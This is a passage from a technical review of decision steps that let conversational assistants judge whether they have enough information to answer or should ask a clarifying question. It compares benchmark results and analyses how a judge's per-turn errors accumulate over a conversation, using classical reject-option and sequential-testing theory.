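As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparison with a stronger language model as the external judge. The closest later test is by Kamiński and colleagues (October 2026). When their classifier flagged a turn as insufficient, the assistant asked a question, which the simulated user answered if it could. The conversations covered math problems, short Python functions and sentences written from data, and the researchers measured success at the end of each conversation.

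| Result (%) | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no gate | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Success, classifier gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Premature-answer rate, no gate → gate | 98 → 43 | 99 → 62 | 94 → 23 | 92 → 69 |
| Insufficient turns that the gate flagged | 75 | 70 | 90 | 68 |
| Flagged turns that were insufficient | 88 | 86 | 74 | 85 |

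The gate significantly improved success for Granite and Gemma and significantly reduced it for Qwen. Ministral's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. These results are better than those of the earlier gates. The last two rows show the judge's errors, which *Found in Conversation* does not report. Between 12% and 26% of the turns that the gate flagged were already sufficient, so it made many mistakes even on the two models it helped.

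The better results may not be due to the change of judge, because Kamiński and colleagues also used newer assistants, different tasks and a specific form of deferral. Their table confirms that a success score can miss much of what a gate does. For Qwen, the premature-answer rate fell by more than half while success went down.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) compares judges of several kinds and sizes on a different decision, whether an AI agent should go ahead with an action. Every judge tested raised the share of tasks the agents completed on a single try, by 9.4 to 18.7 percentage points. The best judge depended on input length, the decision threshold and the kind of check, as well as on the model's capacity. Checking a proposed action is also a different problem from noticing that a user has left something out, so these gains don't establish that a stronger judge would have made the gates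 in *Found in Conversation* work.

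## Where has a separate decision step helped?

Both gates in *Found in Conversation* lowered accuracy on most models, but other systems that separate when to answer from what to answer have done better than systems that don't. Unlike those gates, most of the newer systems with a separate decision step were tested with simulated users who revealed a missing detail only when asked. An assistant that answered at once never got the detail, so a step that made it ask could raise accuracy just by gathering information. In the sharded benchmark, the user keeps supplying details whether or not the assistant asks, so a gate can improve accuracy much less this way.

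### Quiz bowl and rule texts

The idea of a separate decision step is older than chatbots. Quiz bowl is a trivia contest in which players hear a question word by word and may interrupt with an answer. The clues start obscure and get easier. For example, a question about *The Magic Flute* begins with a clue about a role its librettist played at the premiere and ends with the clue that it is a Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument.

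*Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that plays the game with two independent parts. A guesser picks the most likely answer, and a buzzer decides after each word whether to give that answer or wait. In exhibition matches over several years, the program was competitive with some of the best human players. The matches didn't include a version without a separate buzzer, so we can't tell from them how much the separation contributed.

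The buzzer's task also differs from a gate's. Quiz-bowl writers make sure that even the first clue fits only one answer, so a player who knows enough can answer almost from the start. The buzzer therefore estimates whether the guesser is right rather than whether information is missing. It also has a guess to evaluate, whereas the gates in *Found in Conversation* ran before the assistant had written anything.

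Missing information is central to ShARC, a dataset introduced in *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (2018). For instance, a user asks whether they qualify for statutory maternity leave, and the system has the rule's text but may not know the user's circumstances. At each turn, it must output yes, no, irrelevant, or a follow-up question. *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (2025) reports that the dataset contains 948 rule texts.

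To choose correctly, a system has to find the conditions in the text, check which ones the user has already addressed, and work out whether the user must meet all of them or only one. The *E3* model (Zhong and Zettlemoyer, 2019) follows this procedure. It extracts the rules, identifies those the conversation has settled, and rewrites the others as questions. It achieved the best result on ShARC at the time.

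However, high scores on ShARC don't necessarily mean that a model has understood the rules. *Neural Conversational QA* (2019) found that in 74.6% of the training examples with a yes or no answer, the answer repeated the user's last reply. Another question was also less likely to be needed as the conversation went on. A model could exploit both patterns without interpreting the text.

Even so, a rule text gives the decision step a written list of conditions to check, which the judge in the snowball problem lacks.

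### Asking only about ambiguous questions

In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) tested a separate decision step with a large language model. They made ambiguous versions of 200 trivia questions, for example changing "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" to "Where in England was she born?"

In CLAM, the model reads five labeled examples, then the new question, then the words "This question is ambiguous:". The probability it gives to "True" as the next word is a graded score of ambiguity. If the score is high, the model asks a clarifying question, and a second model, which has the original question, replies as the user. The system must answer after this single round of clarification.

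The table compares CLAM with three alternatives. In the last two columns, a correct answer earns less credit if the system asked the user to clarify a question that was already clear.

| Accuracy (%) | No penalty | Credit cut by 20% | Credit cut by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Prompt that says to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Always ask | 53.5 | 48.3 | 40.4 |
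| CLAM | 54.8 | 54.4 | 53.9 |

Without a penalty for unnecessary questions, always asking does nearly as well as CLAM. Almost all of CLAM's gain over the default prompt therefore comes from getting the missing detail, and the judge mainly helps by sparing users those questions.

The second row is the best evidence here for a separate step. The model, text-davinci-002, could recognize ambiguity when a prompt asked only about that, but it rarely asked for clarification when the instruction to do so was part of the answering prompt. It dates from 2022, and newer models may follow such an instruction better. The ambiguity was also easy to detect, since a "she" with no name before it is visibly incomplete.

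### MediQ's simulated consultations

MediQ, the medical benchmark introduced earlier, has the most complete of the early designs. Li and colleagues took 1,272 exam-style cases and 140 cases of skin disease, and gave the model that plays the doctor only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A second model plays the patient and has the rest of the record as a list of single facts. It can only select up to two of these facts or reply that it can't answer. This restriction raised the share of the patient's statements that matched the record to about 89%, from 56% when the model answered in its own words.

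The doctor's side works in five steps:

1. The model writes a paragraph assessing the case and noting possible gaps. It does this only once.
2. A judging prompt asks how confident the model is that it can choose the right option.
3. If confidence is too low, another prompt has the model write one narrow question for the patient.
4. The program adds the question and the reply to the log, and the judge runs again.
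5. Once confidence is high enough, a final prompt tells the model to assume that it has enough information and reply with only the letter of its choice.

Of the three verdict formats described earlier, the five-point scale defines each rating for the model. "Very Confident" means that the evidence supports one option and eliminates the others, while "Very Unconfident" means that a choice would be close to a random guess. All three formats measure confidence in the answer, not whether the patient has mentioned everything relevant. Confidence is probably easier to judge, because the model can check which options the evidence hasn't eliminated.

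The best version used the five ratings, asked for written reasons, and averaged three runs of the judge. The table gives its results with GPT-3.5.

| Accuracy of GPT-3.5 (%) | Exam cases | Skin cases |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 55.8 | 82.1 |
| First description only, no questions allowed | 45.6 | 53.6 |
| One prompt that lets the model ask or answer | 42.2 | 45.0 |
| Separate judge, best version | 50.2 | 59.3 |

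Giving the model the option to ask within a single prompt lowered its accuracy. In most cases it asked nothing, and when it did ask, the replies didn't always help. With a separate judge, it did better than with the single prompt or with no questions. When Li and colleagues repeated the skin cases five times, the separate judge scored between 57.1 and 60.0 and the single prompt between 43.6 and 47.1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But using the judge recovered only 45% of the accuracy lost to missing information on the exam cases and 20% on the skin cases.

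With a higher confidence threshold, the system asked more questions, and accuracy improved before leveling off, perhaps because later questions were often irrelevant or repetitive. In another test, the system asked the same number of questions for every patient, and accuracy fell when that number was too high. Gathering more information therefore explains part of the gain, but a judge that can stop the questioning also helps. The reported gains on the exam cases may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried a range of thresholds on those cases and reported each method's best result.

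The benefit also varied by subject and by model. With interaction, accuracy rose from 18.2% to 45.5% on eye-disease questions but sometimes fell on questions in family medicine and psychiatry. Among the older Llama 2 models, the separate judge raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the skin cases from 32.1% to 37.1%, but lowered the 13-billion model's from 45.7% to 38.6% and the 70-billion model's from 45.7% to 42.1%. With only 140 cases, differences of this size are uncertain.

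Li and colleagues conclude that smaller models still struggle in this setting. All five assistants in *Found in Conversation* had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so model size may be one reason those gates did worse.

### Choosing after drafting both replies

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, studied requests such as "What size is that jacket?" in a simulated shop with several jackets. At each turn, the assistant either asks about one attribute, such as brand, price or position, or names an item. It earns 1 point for the right item, loses 1 for a wrong one, and pays 0.1 for each question, up to a limit of three. The average score is therefore:

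- score = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × average number of questions

In a method called BACE, a 7-billion-parameter model writes both a question and an answer at every turn. A small trained chooser then estimates the value of each draft and sends the one it rates higher. Training the chooser leaves the writing model unchanged, so learning when to ask can't make the questions worse.

| Method | Average score |
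|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.486 |
| Never asks | 0.584 |
| ArCHer (trains both the writer and the chooser) | 0.918 |
| Imitation of an ideal questioner | 0.938 |
| BACE | 0.940 |

The untrained model asked a question in 51.9% of conversations that needed none and asked nothing in 73.9% of those that needed one. Most of its questions were not attempts to identify the item, and many were offers to add something to the shopping cart.

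BACE fixes this, but so does imitation, which trains a single model to decide and write in one pass. A high score therefore didn't require a separate chooser. BACE's clearest advantage over imitation was in the conversations that called for the full three questions, of which the test had only 48. BACE found the right item with the right number of questions in 56% of them, compared with 48% for imitation, a difference of about four conversations.

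The decision was also unusually simple. As with ShARC, the system could check the conversation against an explicit list. The assistant receives a list of the items the shopper could mean, which has only one entry when the request is clear. More than 99% of the chooser's decisions followed the rule of asking whenever more than one item remained possible.

### Estimating what a question is worth

A missing detail doesn't always matter. Suppose a travel assistant has found two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the assistant choose, whereas asking about an arrival deadline could.

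Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, base their decision step on this difference. For a conversation *h* and a possible question *z*, they define the question's value as:

- value(*h*, *z*) = expected result if the assistant asks *z* first − expected result if it simply proceeds

To measure a question's value during training, the researchers continue the same conversation several times with the same hidden user goal. In some continuations the system asks the question first, and in others the assistant proceeds without asking. The researchers use the difference in results to train a small controller to predict the value of future questions. They also use these results to train the assistant. Because a question's value depends on how the assistant uses the reply (an assistant that ignores it gains nothing from asking), they keep updating the controller as the assistant changes.

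In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero. Otherwise the controller stays inactive for the rest of the conversation, and the assistant continues as usual and can still ask its own questions. Unlike a gate that returns "no", the controller never leaves the user with only a refusal.

The researchers also tested three simpler decision steps on the same assistant, Qwen3-4B, without training it. These were their version of CLAM; INTENT-SIM, which asks a question when the model is uncertain what the user intends; and VoI-Gate, which compares the model's own estimates of success with and without a question. They tuned each method's threshold separately for each benchmark. The table covers four of the ten settings.

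| Score (%) | Travel planning | Guessing a hidden target | Airline service | Questions with missing details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decision step | 26.7 | 49.1 | 23.8 | 38.7 |
| CLAM | 46.2 | 20.3 | 28.5 | 45.0 |
| INTENT-SIM | 27.6 | 52.0 | 33.3 | 42.1 |
| VoI-Gate | 49.2 | 39.0 | 31.7 | 44.6 |
| CLEAT | 63.7 | 57.7 | 35.0 | 48.4 |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings. The simpler methods were less consistent. CLAM raised the travel score by almost 20 points but cut the guessing game score by more than half. The game works like twenty questions, so the assistant already has to ask questions to play. Extra clarifying questions may have used up turns it needed, though the experiment didn't test this.

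CLEAT's separate decision step, the controller, helped mainly as a way to train a better assistant. Most of the gain remained when the trained assistant chose its own actions. On travel planning, it still scored 59.5, keeping about 33 of the 37 points gained. Removing the controller lowered scores by 0.4 to 6.1 points across the six settings where the researchers made this comparison.

### Separate detectors for coding agents

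Coding agents, which edit software with little supervision, often have to work from incomplete instructions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) created an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software-repair tasks. They found that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones.

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested a system in which one part looks for missing information while a separate part writes the code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, a framework for running coding agents, the system resolved 69.4% of underspecified tasks, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones. This is one of the more relevant results for current chatbots because the model is much stronger than those in *Found in Conversation*. However, the added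 part uses extra computation, which may account for some of the gain.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach still misses many necessary questions because it relies on the model's own judgment of whether to ask. Like CLEAT, CONTRA instead tests whether a reply would change the outcome. It collects many candidate questions, generates programs based on different possible answers to each one, and checks whether the programs behave differently when they run. If they don't, the answer probably doesn't matter.

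With the same underlying model, CONTRA had an F1 score of 19.9%, compared with 9.6% for Claude Code and 10.6% for OpenHands. All three scores are low on this measure, which is high only when a system asks most of the necessary questions and few unnecessary ones.

A detector that misses many gaps can still help a coding agent. When it misses one, the agent makes the assumption it would have made anyway. An unnecessary question takes some of the user's time, but the agent can still finish the task. On the sharded benchmark, an unnecessary deferral at the end does more harm.

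### Which features seem to matter

The more successful systems have several features in common, but the evidence that each one helps is uneven.

The best-supported condition for success is that the user can supply the missing information. The large gains in CLAM and MediQ depended on this. Questions the user couldn't answer were harmful; when Li and colleagues removed them from the log of the single-prompt version of MediQ, accuracy rose by about two percentage points. These tests may therefore overstate what a gate would achieve with real users, who don't always know the answer and often volunteer details.

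Targeted questions also seem to help, since MediQ did worse when its question writer didn't have the judge's notes. Kamiński and colleagues showed, by testing a random gate, that timing matters too.

A graded score doesn't seem to help much by itself. It made little difference in MediQ. In the CLEAT experiments, CLAM and VoI-Gate used graded scores with tuned thresholds, but both did worse than no decision step in the guessing game. A score lets a builder adjust how often the system asks, but it can't correct a judge that measures the wrong thing.

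Several of the systems also force an answer eventually. CLAM answers after one question, MediQ's final prompt accepts only a letter, and the simulated shop allows only three questions. None of these studies isolated the effect of forcing an answer, but a forced answer would keep a gate from waiting past the last shard. A researcher could add the same rule to the failed gates by ignoring the judge on the final turn. A deployed chatbot couldn't apply that rule exactly, because it can't predict which message will be the user's last.

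## How do a judge's errors add up over a conversation?

A judge runs again at every turn, so even a small error rate per turn can affect a large share of conversations. Suppose that a conversation becomes sufficient at turn N, and let:

- *a* = the chance of a false yes at each insufficient turn
- *b* = the chance of a false no at each sufficient turn

The simplest calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same throughout, that an error at one turn doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, and that the assistant answers after every yes and never after a no. The judge has to block an answer at each of the N − 1 insufficient turns and then allow one at turn N:

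- chance of no premature answer = (1 − *a*)^(N−1)
- chance of no error at all = (1 − *a*)^(N−1) × (1 − *b*)

For a five-turn conversation like the snowball problem, this gives:

| Error rates per turn | No premature answer | No error at all |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = *b* = 0.10 | 0.656 | 0.590 |
| *a* = *b* = 0.02 | 0.922 | 0.904 |

A judge that is right 90% of the time at each turn completes only 59% of these conversations without a mistake. To complete 90% of them without a mistake, it has to be right 98% of the time at each turn. The chance of avoiding a premature answer falls as conversations get longer, to 0.387 for ten turns with *a* = 0.1.

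An error doesn't always ruin the conversation, since the assistant may correct a premature answer later, as it did in the muffin example.

### Errors that repeat

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful because the judge reads nearly the same text each time. At turn 4 of the snowball problem, it reads the same three messages as before and one new one. If it missed a gap at turn 3 and the new message doesn't draw attention to that gap, it will probably miss it again.

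In the extreme case, errors are fully correlated. The judge returns a yes at every insufficient turn in one conversation out of ten and never returns a false yes in the other nine. The error rate per turn is still 0.1, but the chance of no premature answer is 0.9 instead of 0.656. The average number of premature answers is still 0.4 per conversation, but they are concentrated in fewer conversations.

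Errors can also cluster at one turn, which has the opposite effect. If the judge never errs at the first three turns but returns a false yes 40% of the time at the fourth, its average error rate is again 0.1 per turn, but the chance of avoiding a premature answer is only 0.6. The snowball problem resembles this case because the problem looks complete only at turn 4.

Several studies have tested how often LLM judges give the same verdict on identical text. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 records of agents' work eight times each, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the records. GPT-4o-mini, the external judge in *Found in Conversation*, is also consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured its self-agreement at 0.959 on one benchmark and 0.896 on another, where 1 is perfect.

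A judge can give the same rating every time and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B repeated its rating exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but Llama's ratings agreed less well with people's. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found more variation. On average, a majority vote needed 11 verdicts to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50. Some of a judge's errors are therefore random, and others persist however often it runs.

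Unlike a conversation, these studies didn't add a new message between verdicts. The results of Kamiński and colleagues, whose scripts averaged about 2.7 insufficient turns per conversation, allow a rough check of what happens across turns. If the gate's misses were fully correlated, the share of conversations with a premature answer would equal the share of insufficient turns it missed. If they were independent, the formula above would give a much higher share.

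| Conversations with a premature answer (%) | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, fully correlated misses | 25 | 30 | 10 | 32 |
| Predicted, independent misses | 54 | 62 | 25 | 65 |
| Measured | 43 | 62 | 23 | 69 |

On all four models, the measured shares are closer to the prediction for independent misses. The check is imprecise because the gated conversations ran longer than the scripts and some premature answers came on turns when the gate had called for a question. The judge was also a classifier whose score changed a lot with each message, whereas a prompted judge may repeat its errors more.

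### Delayed answers and lost answers

The cost of a false no depends on whether the conversation continues. If the user can always send another message, the judge gets another chance. Let *D* be the expected number of extra turns. With probability *b*, the judge blocks the answer, which uses up one turn and leaves the user in the same position as before:

- *D* = *b* × (1 + *D*), so *D* = *b* / (1 − *b*)

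With *b* = 0.1, the delay averages 0.11 turns, or one extra turn in every nine conversations. Even with *b* = 0.5, it averages only one turn.

If the conversation ends at turn N, however, as in *Found in Conversation*, a false no means the assistant never gives its answer. At the same error rate of 0.1, the assistant loses a tenth of the answers it would have given.

Real users are somewhere in between. Suppose a user gives up after each unnecessary deferral with probability *q*. The chance *L* of losing the answer is then:

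- *L* = *b* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *L*), so *L* = *bq* / (1 − *b*(1 − *q*))

If one user in five gives up each time, a judge with *b* = 0.1 loses about 2% of answers and one with *b* = 0.3 loses about 8%.

Both results assume that the judge might change its verdict at the next turn. If its false noes are fully correlated, one complete conversation in ten never gets an answer. Correlated errors limit how many conversations get a premature answer, but they can make a short delay permanent.

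### Moving the threshold

If the judge returns a score, a builder can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Kamiński and colleagues calculated this tradeoff for single questions, some of which lacked the information needed to answer them. Their system refuses fewer questions at a higher threshold.

| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B: unanswerable questions it answered (%) | 11.2 | 13.9 | 21.9 |
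| Qwen3.5-9B: answerable questions it refused (%) | 72.6 | 64.3 | 47.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B: unanswerable questions it answered (%) | 15.9 | 27.4 | 61.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B: answerable questions it refused (%) | 73.0 | 58.6 | 23.7 |

The tradeoff differs between the models. From 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen loses about 11 points on unanswerable questions and gains 25 on answerable ones, while Granite loses 46 and gains 49.

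A five-turn conversation has four chances for a false yes and only one for a false no, so a stricter gate can reduce the number of conversations with an error. For example, lowering the false-yes rate *a* from 0.1 to 0.05 while raising the false-no rate *b* from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance of an error-free conversation from 0.59 to 0.65. But it also doubles the number of answers blocked at the end. If a lost answer is worse than a premature one that the assistant can correct, the stricter gate is the worse choice. The builder therefore has to decide how serious each error is before choosing a threshold.

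### Deriving a threshold from costs

Kamiński and colleagues also tested a threshold based on three quantities. An extra exchange with the user costs *k*, asking when the conversation is already sufficient costs an additional *l*, and *acc* is the assistant's accuracy when it has all the information. Their formula is:

- threshold = (*k* + *l* − 1 + *acc*) / (*acc* + *l*)

The following payoffs are one set that produces it:

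| | Something is missing | Nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 − *k* | 1 − *k* − *l* |
| Answer | 0 | *acc* |

Let *p* be the probability that something is missing. The expected payoffs are:

- asking: *p*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *k* − *l*) = 1 − *k* − *l* + *pl*
- answering: (1 − *p*) × *acc*

Asking is at least as good as answering when 1 − *k* − *l* + *pl* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *acc*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*acc* + *l*) ≥ *k* + *l* − 1 + *acc*, and dividing by *acc* + *l* gives the formula.

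Kamiński and colleagues set *k* = 0.1 and *l* = 0.7. For an assistant with an accuracy of 0.8, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4, where asking and answering are both worth 0.48. The assistant should ask whenever there is at least a 40% chance that something is missing. In their tests, this kind of threshold did not improve on the fixed value of 0.5.

The payoffs questionably give a necessary question full credit minus a penalty for the exchange, as if the assistant always answered correctly afterward. With *acc* = 0.8, a necessary question is worth 0.9, more than an informed answer. If *l* were zero, the threshold would be negative, and the assistant would ask even when certain that nothing was missing.

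A more realistic version replaces the 1 in both "ask" payoffs with *acc*, because the assistant still has to answer after the user replies. The threshold becomes (*k* + *l*) / (*acc* + *l*), or 0.53 with the same numbers. A less accurate assistant should now ask less often, because it is less able to use what it learns. Under the original formula it should ask more often, because a question earns the same credit however weak the assistant is.

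Both versions treat each turn as a separate decision. They leave out the chance that the user will volunteer the missing detail, and the chance that the user can't supply it.

### Rejecting an input

Engineers faced a similar choice in the 1950s, when they built machines to read printed characters. A machine could either identify a character or reject it and leave it to a person. C. K. Chow derived the best rule for this choice in 1957 and analyzed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

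The rule is to reject an input when the most probable identification has a probability below 1 − *t*. The value of *t* depends on the costs of the three possible outcomes:

- *t* = (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and 0.1 for a rejection, the machine should reject any input with more than a 10% chance of error. The formula that Kamiński and colleagues used gives the same rule when *acc* = 1 and *l* = 0, since the threshold is then *k*.

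Chow also showed that as errors become rarer, avoiding each one requires more rejections. In one of the paper's examples, a machine has to distinguish two equally common classes using a single measurement, which follows a bell curve for each class. If the two averages are two standard deviations apart, Chow's equations give an error rate of 15.9% with no rejections. Reducing it to 4.5% means rejecting 33% of inputs, and reducing it to 1.8% means rejecting 52%. The first reduction takes about three rejections for each error avoided, and going from 4.5% to 1.8% takes about seven. The machine would have identified many of the rejected inputs correctly.

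Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in the estimated probabilities make a single threshold suboptimal, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A gate that uses one threshold for different tasks can have the same problem. In the single-question tests by Kamiński and colleagues, the threshold of 0.5 flagged 94% to 99% of math questions for two models and none of the questions about a passage of text. The scores still ranked questions better than chance in most cases, so a separate threshold for each task might have worked better.

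### Waiting for more evidence

Unlike a character the machine rejects, a deferred conversation comes back to the judge with another message. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) studies decisions of this kind, in which the tester responds to each observation by accepting a hypothesis, rejecting it, or collecting another observation.

Wald's test uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observations so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. The tester stops when the ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The test doesn't require independent observations, although the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes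 that dependence can make the ratio harder to compute.

Wald's upper limit controls the error rate for a whole test, but a gate's threshold usually controls it only for one turn. If Wald's limit is 10, the chance of ever crossing it by mistake is at most 10%, no matter how many observations the tester collects. A judge with a 10% chance of a false yes at each turn has a 34% chance of giving at least one false yes over four turns.

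Wald's guarantee is for a test in which the truth of the hypothesis doesn't change. A conversation can go from insufficient to sufficient, so a builder can't apply the guarantee directly, but can still set an error limit for the whole conversation. A false-yes rate of 2.5% per turn keeps the chance of a premature answer over four insufficient turns to at most 10%, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the rate can be only slightly higher, about 2.6%.

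### Requiring two yeses

One possible fix is to run two judges at each turn and allow an answer only if both return yes. If their errors are independent, the chance of a false yes falls from *a* to *a*², but the chance of a false no rises from *b* to 1 − (1 − *b*)² because either judge can block an answer when the conversation is complete.

The benefit depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLMs from seven model families, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset. Kohli converts such correlations into an effective number of independent votes:

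- effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

Nine correlated judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges, and two judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.44. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

The next table applies this correlation to two judges, each with *a* = *b* = 0.1, over a five-turn conversation, assuming that errors at different turns are independent.

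| Rule | False yes per turn | False no | No premature answer | No error at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.656 | 0.590 |
| Two yeses, independent judges | 0.010 | 0.190 | 0.961 | 0.778 |
| Two yeses, error correlation of 0.39 | 0.045 | 0.155 | 0.831 | 0.703 |
| Two yeses, identical errors | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.656 | 0.590 |

Running the same judge twice would probably give results close to the last row, so it would double the number of judge calls for little benefit. *ConSol* (2025) uses Wald's test to stop sampling a model once one answer is clearly the most common, which could reduce the number of calls. But this only shows which verdict the model gives most often, not whether that verdict is right. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites research in which methods that rely on consistency did worse than chance at detecting errors a model repeats.

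A different model should help more, though perhaps not with the most serious mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 high-confidence errors from a specialized judging model and gave the same cases to three LLM judges. The LLM judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. None of these studies measured judgments of sufficiency, so the correlation for a gate could be higher or lower.

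A builder could instead require a yes at two consecutive turns. With *a* = 0.1 and independent errors, the chance of no premature answer in five turns rises to 0.97. In the snowball problem, if the judge returned a false yes at turn 4, the assistant would wait, the user would mention the melting, and the second yes would allow the correct answer.

The drawback is that a conversation usually has to continue for at least one turn after it becomes sufficient. If the user can keep talking, the average wait with *b* = 0.1 rises from 0.11 turns to about 1.35. If the conversation ends as soon as it is sufficient, an oracle gate would never allow an answer, because its first yes would come on the last turn. The assistant could answer only if the judge had wrongly returned yes on the turn before.

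### Limiting deferrals

A cap on deferrals keeps a persistent false no from blocking the answer forever. The equivalent in Wald's theory is a truncated test, which forces a decision after a fixed number of observations. Willard (1984) recommended a truncated test for estimating the reliability of a missile system, where each additional observation meant another test of the system.

A cap on deferrals is hard to choose because conversations need different numbers of them. If the user has supplied enough information only at turn N, even a judge that makes no mistakes must defer N − 1 times, so any lower cap forces a premature answer. A cap of four is just enough for a five-turn conversation, but it allows two unnecessary deferrals in a three-turn one.

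A cap that counts only unproductive deferrals would avoid part of this problem. The system could keep asking while the user's replies add information and answer once a reply adds nothing, such as "that's all I know". A persistent false no would then usually add one turn, and the conversation's length alone wouldn't force an early answer. A user who left after the first unnecessary question would still get no answer.

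## How well can a model tell that it has been told enough?

The calculations in the previous section were based on assumed error rates for the judge. Measured rates vary widely across models and tasks, and some errors are unavoidable however capable the judge is.

### The limit on any judge

However capable a judge is, its input is limited to what the user has said, and whether that is enough to answer can depend on something the user hasn't mentioned yet, such as the melting in the snowball problem.

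Let *h* be the share of complete-looking conversations in which the user still has something important to add. If nothing distinguishes these conversations from the rest, a judge can do no better than give them all the same verdict:

- lowest possible error rate = the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*

With *h* = 0.2, a judge that always returns yes is wrong 20% of the time, and one that always returns no is wrong 80% of the time. A judge can do better only with some other clue, such as experience that people who ask for travel plans often forget to mention a budget.

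Researchers usually avoid this problem by defining sufficiency from the text alone. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li et al., 2026) counts a question as answerable when its context supports exactly one answer. By that definition, the snowball problem is answerable after four messages, and the answer is three hours. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces the MT-InfoSeek benchmark. In four of its five subject areas, the model picks its questions from a fixed list, so it can't overlook a fact merely because nobody thought of it. The paper leaves unknown constraints to future work. Real users would add errors from such overlooked facts to the errors these tests measure.

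### Noticing a gap and estimating its size

MT-InfoSeek has 5,251 problems in math, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Each problem on a fixed list has a number *k*, the smallest number of extra facts that is certain to settle the answer. For example, an animal that swims might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking about gills, eggs and feathers identifies the animal in every case, so *k* is 3. But if the first question is about gills and the animal has them, one question is enough. A judge therefore has to reconsider after each reply and can't just count questions.

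In the logic problems, the model reads rules, such as "anyone who is plain and proud is also smart", and has to determine whether a person named Alice has a certain trait. Huang and colleagues asked models how many facts were missing and let them answer zero to four or "not sure". The models called only 0.6% of the problems complete, but they were poor at estimating how many facts were missing.

| Correct estimates (%) | One fact missing | Two missing | Three missing |
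|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.5 | 50.0 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 44.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.5 | 46.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77.0 | 34.0 | 12.5 |

When two facts were missing, models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

The reported results cover only incomplete problems, so a model that labelled every problem incomplete would have scored perfectly. This limits how encouraging the 0.6% is for a gate, which only has to detect whether anything is missing. Underestimating the number of missing facts also matters at later turns, because a judge that counts only one will probably return a yes as soon as the user supplies one.

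The reasoning a model writes before its first question is a better guide to whether it will collect enough information. Models that correctly named a fact they needed were more likely to do so, but a general remark that more information was needed predicted almost nothing. This is another reason to have a judge name the information it finds missing.

The wording of the prompt mattered mainly for smaller models. When the researchers removed a reminder that the information might be insufficient, the share of logic problems in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking collected enough information fell by 14 percentage points, while GPT-5-mini's share hardly changed. A judging prompt also serves as such a reminder, so a separate judge may help a small assistant more than a strong one.

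### Stopping too soon and asking too much

In MT-InfoSeek's main test, the model requests one fact per turn, receives the true value, and can answer at any point within ten turns. The researchers record whether it had enough information when it stopped, regardless of whether its answer was right. The next table covers problems with three missing facts. In the gene problems, the model has to work out the final state of one gene from the starting states of others.

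| Conversations (%) | Logic: had enough when it stopped | Logic: asked more than necessary | Genes: had enough when it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5 | 81.5 | 60.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 90.3 | 81.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 79.0 | 37.5 |
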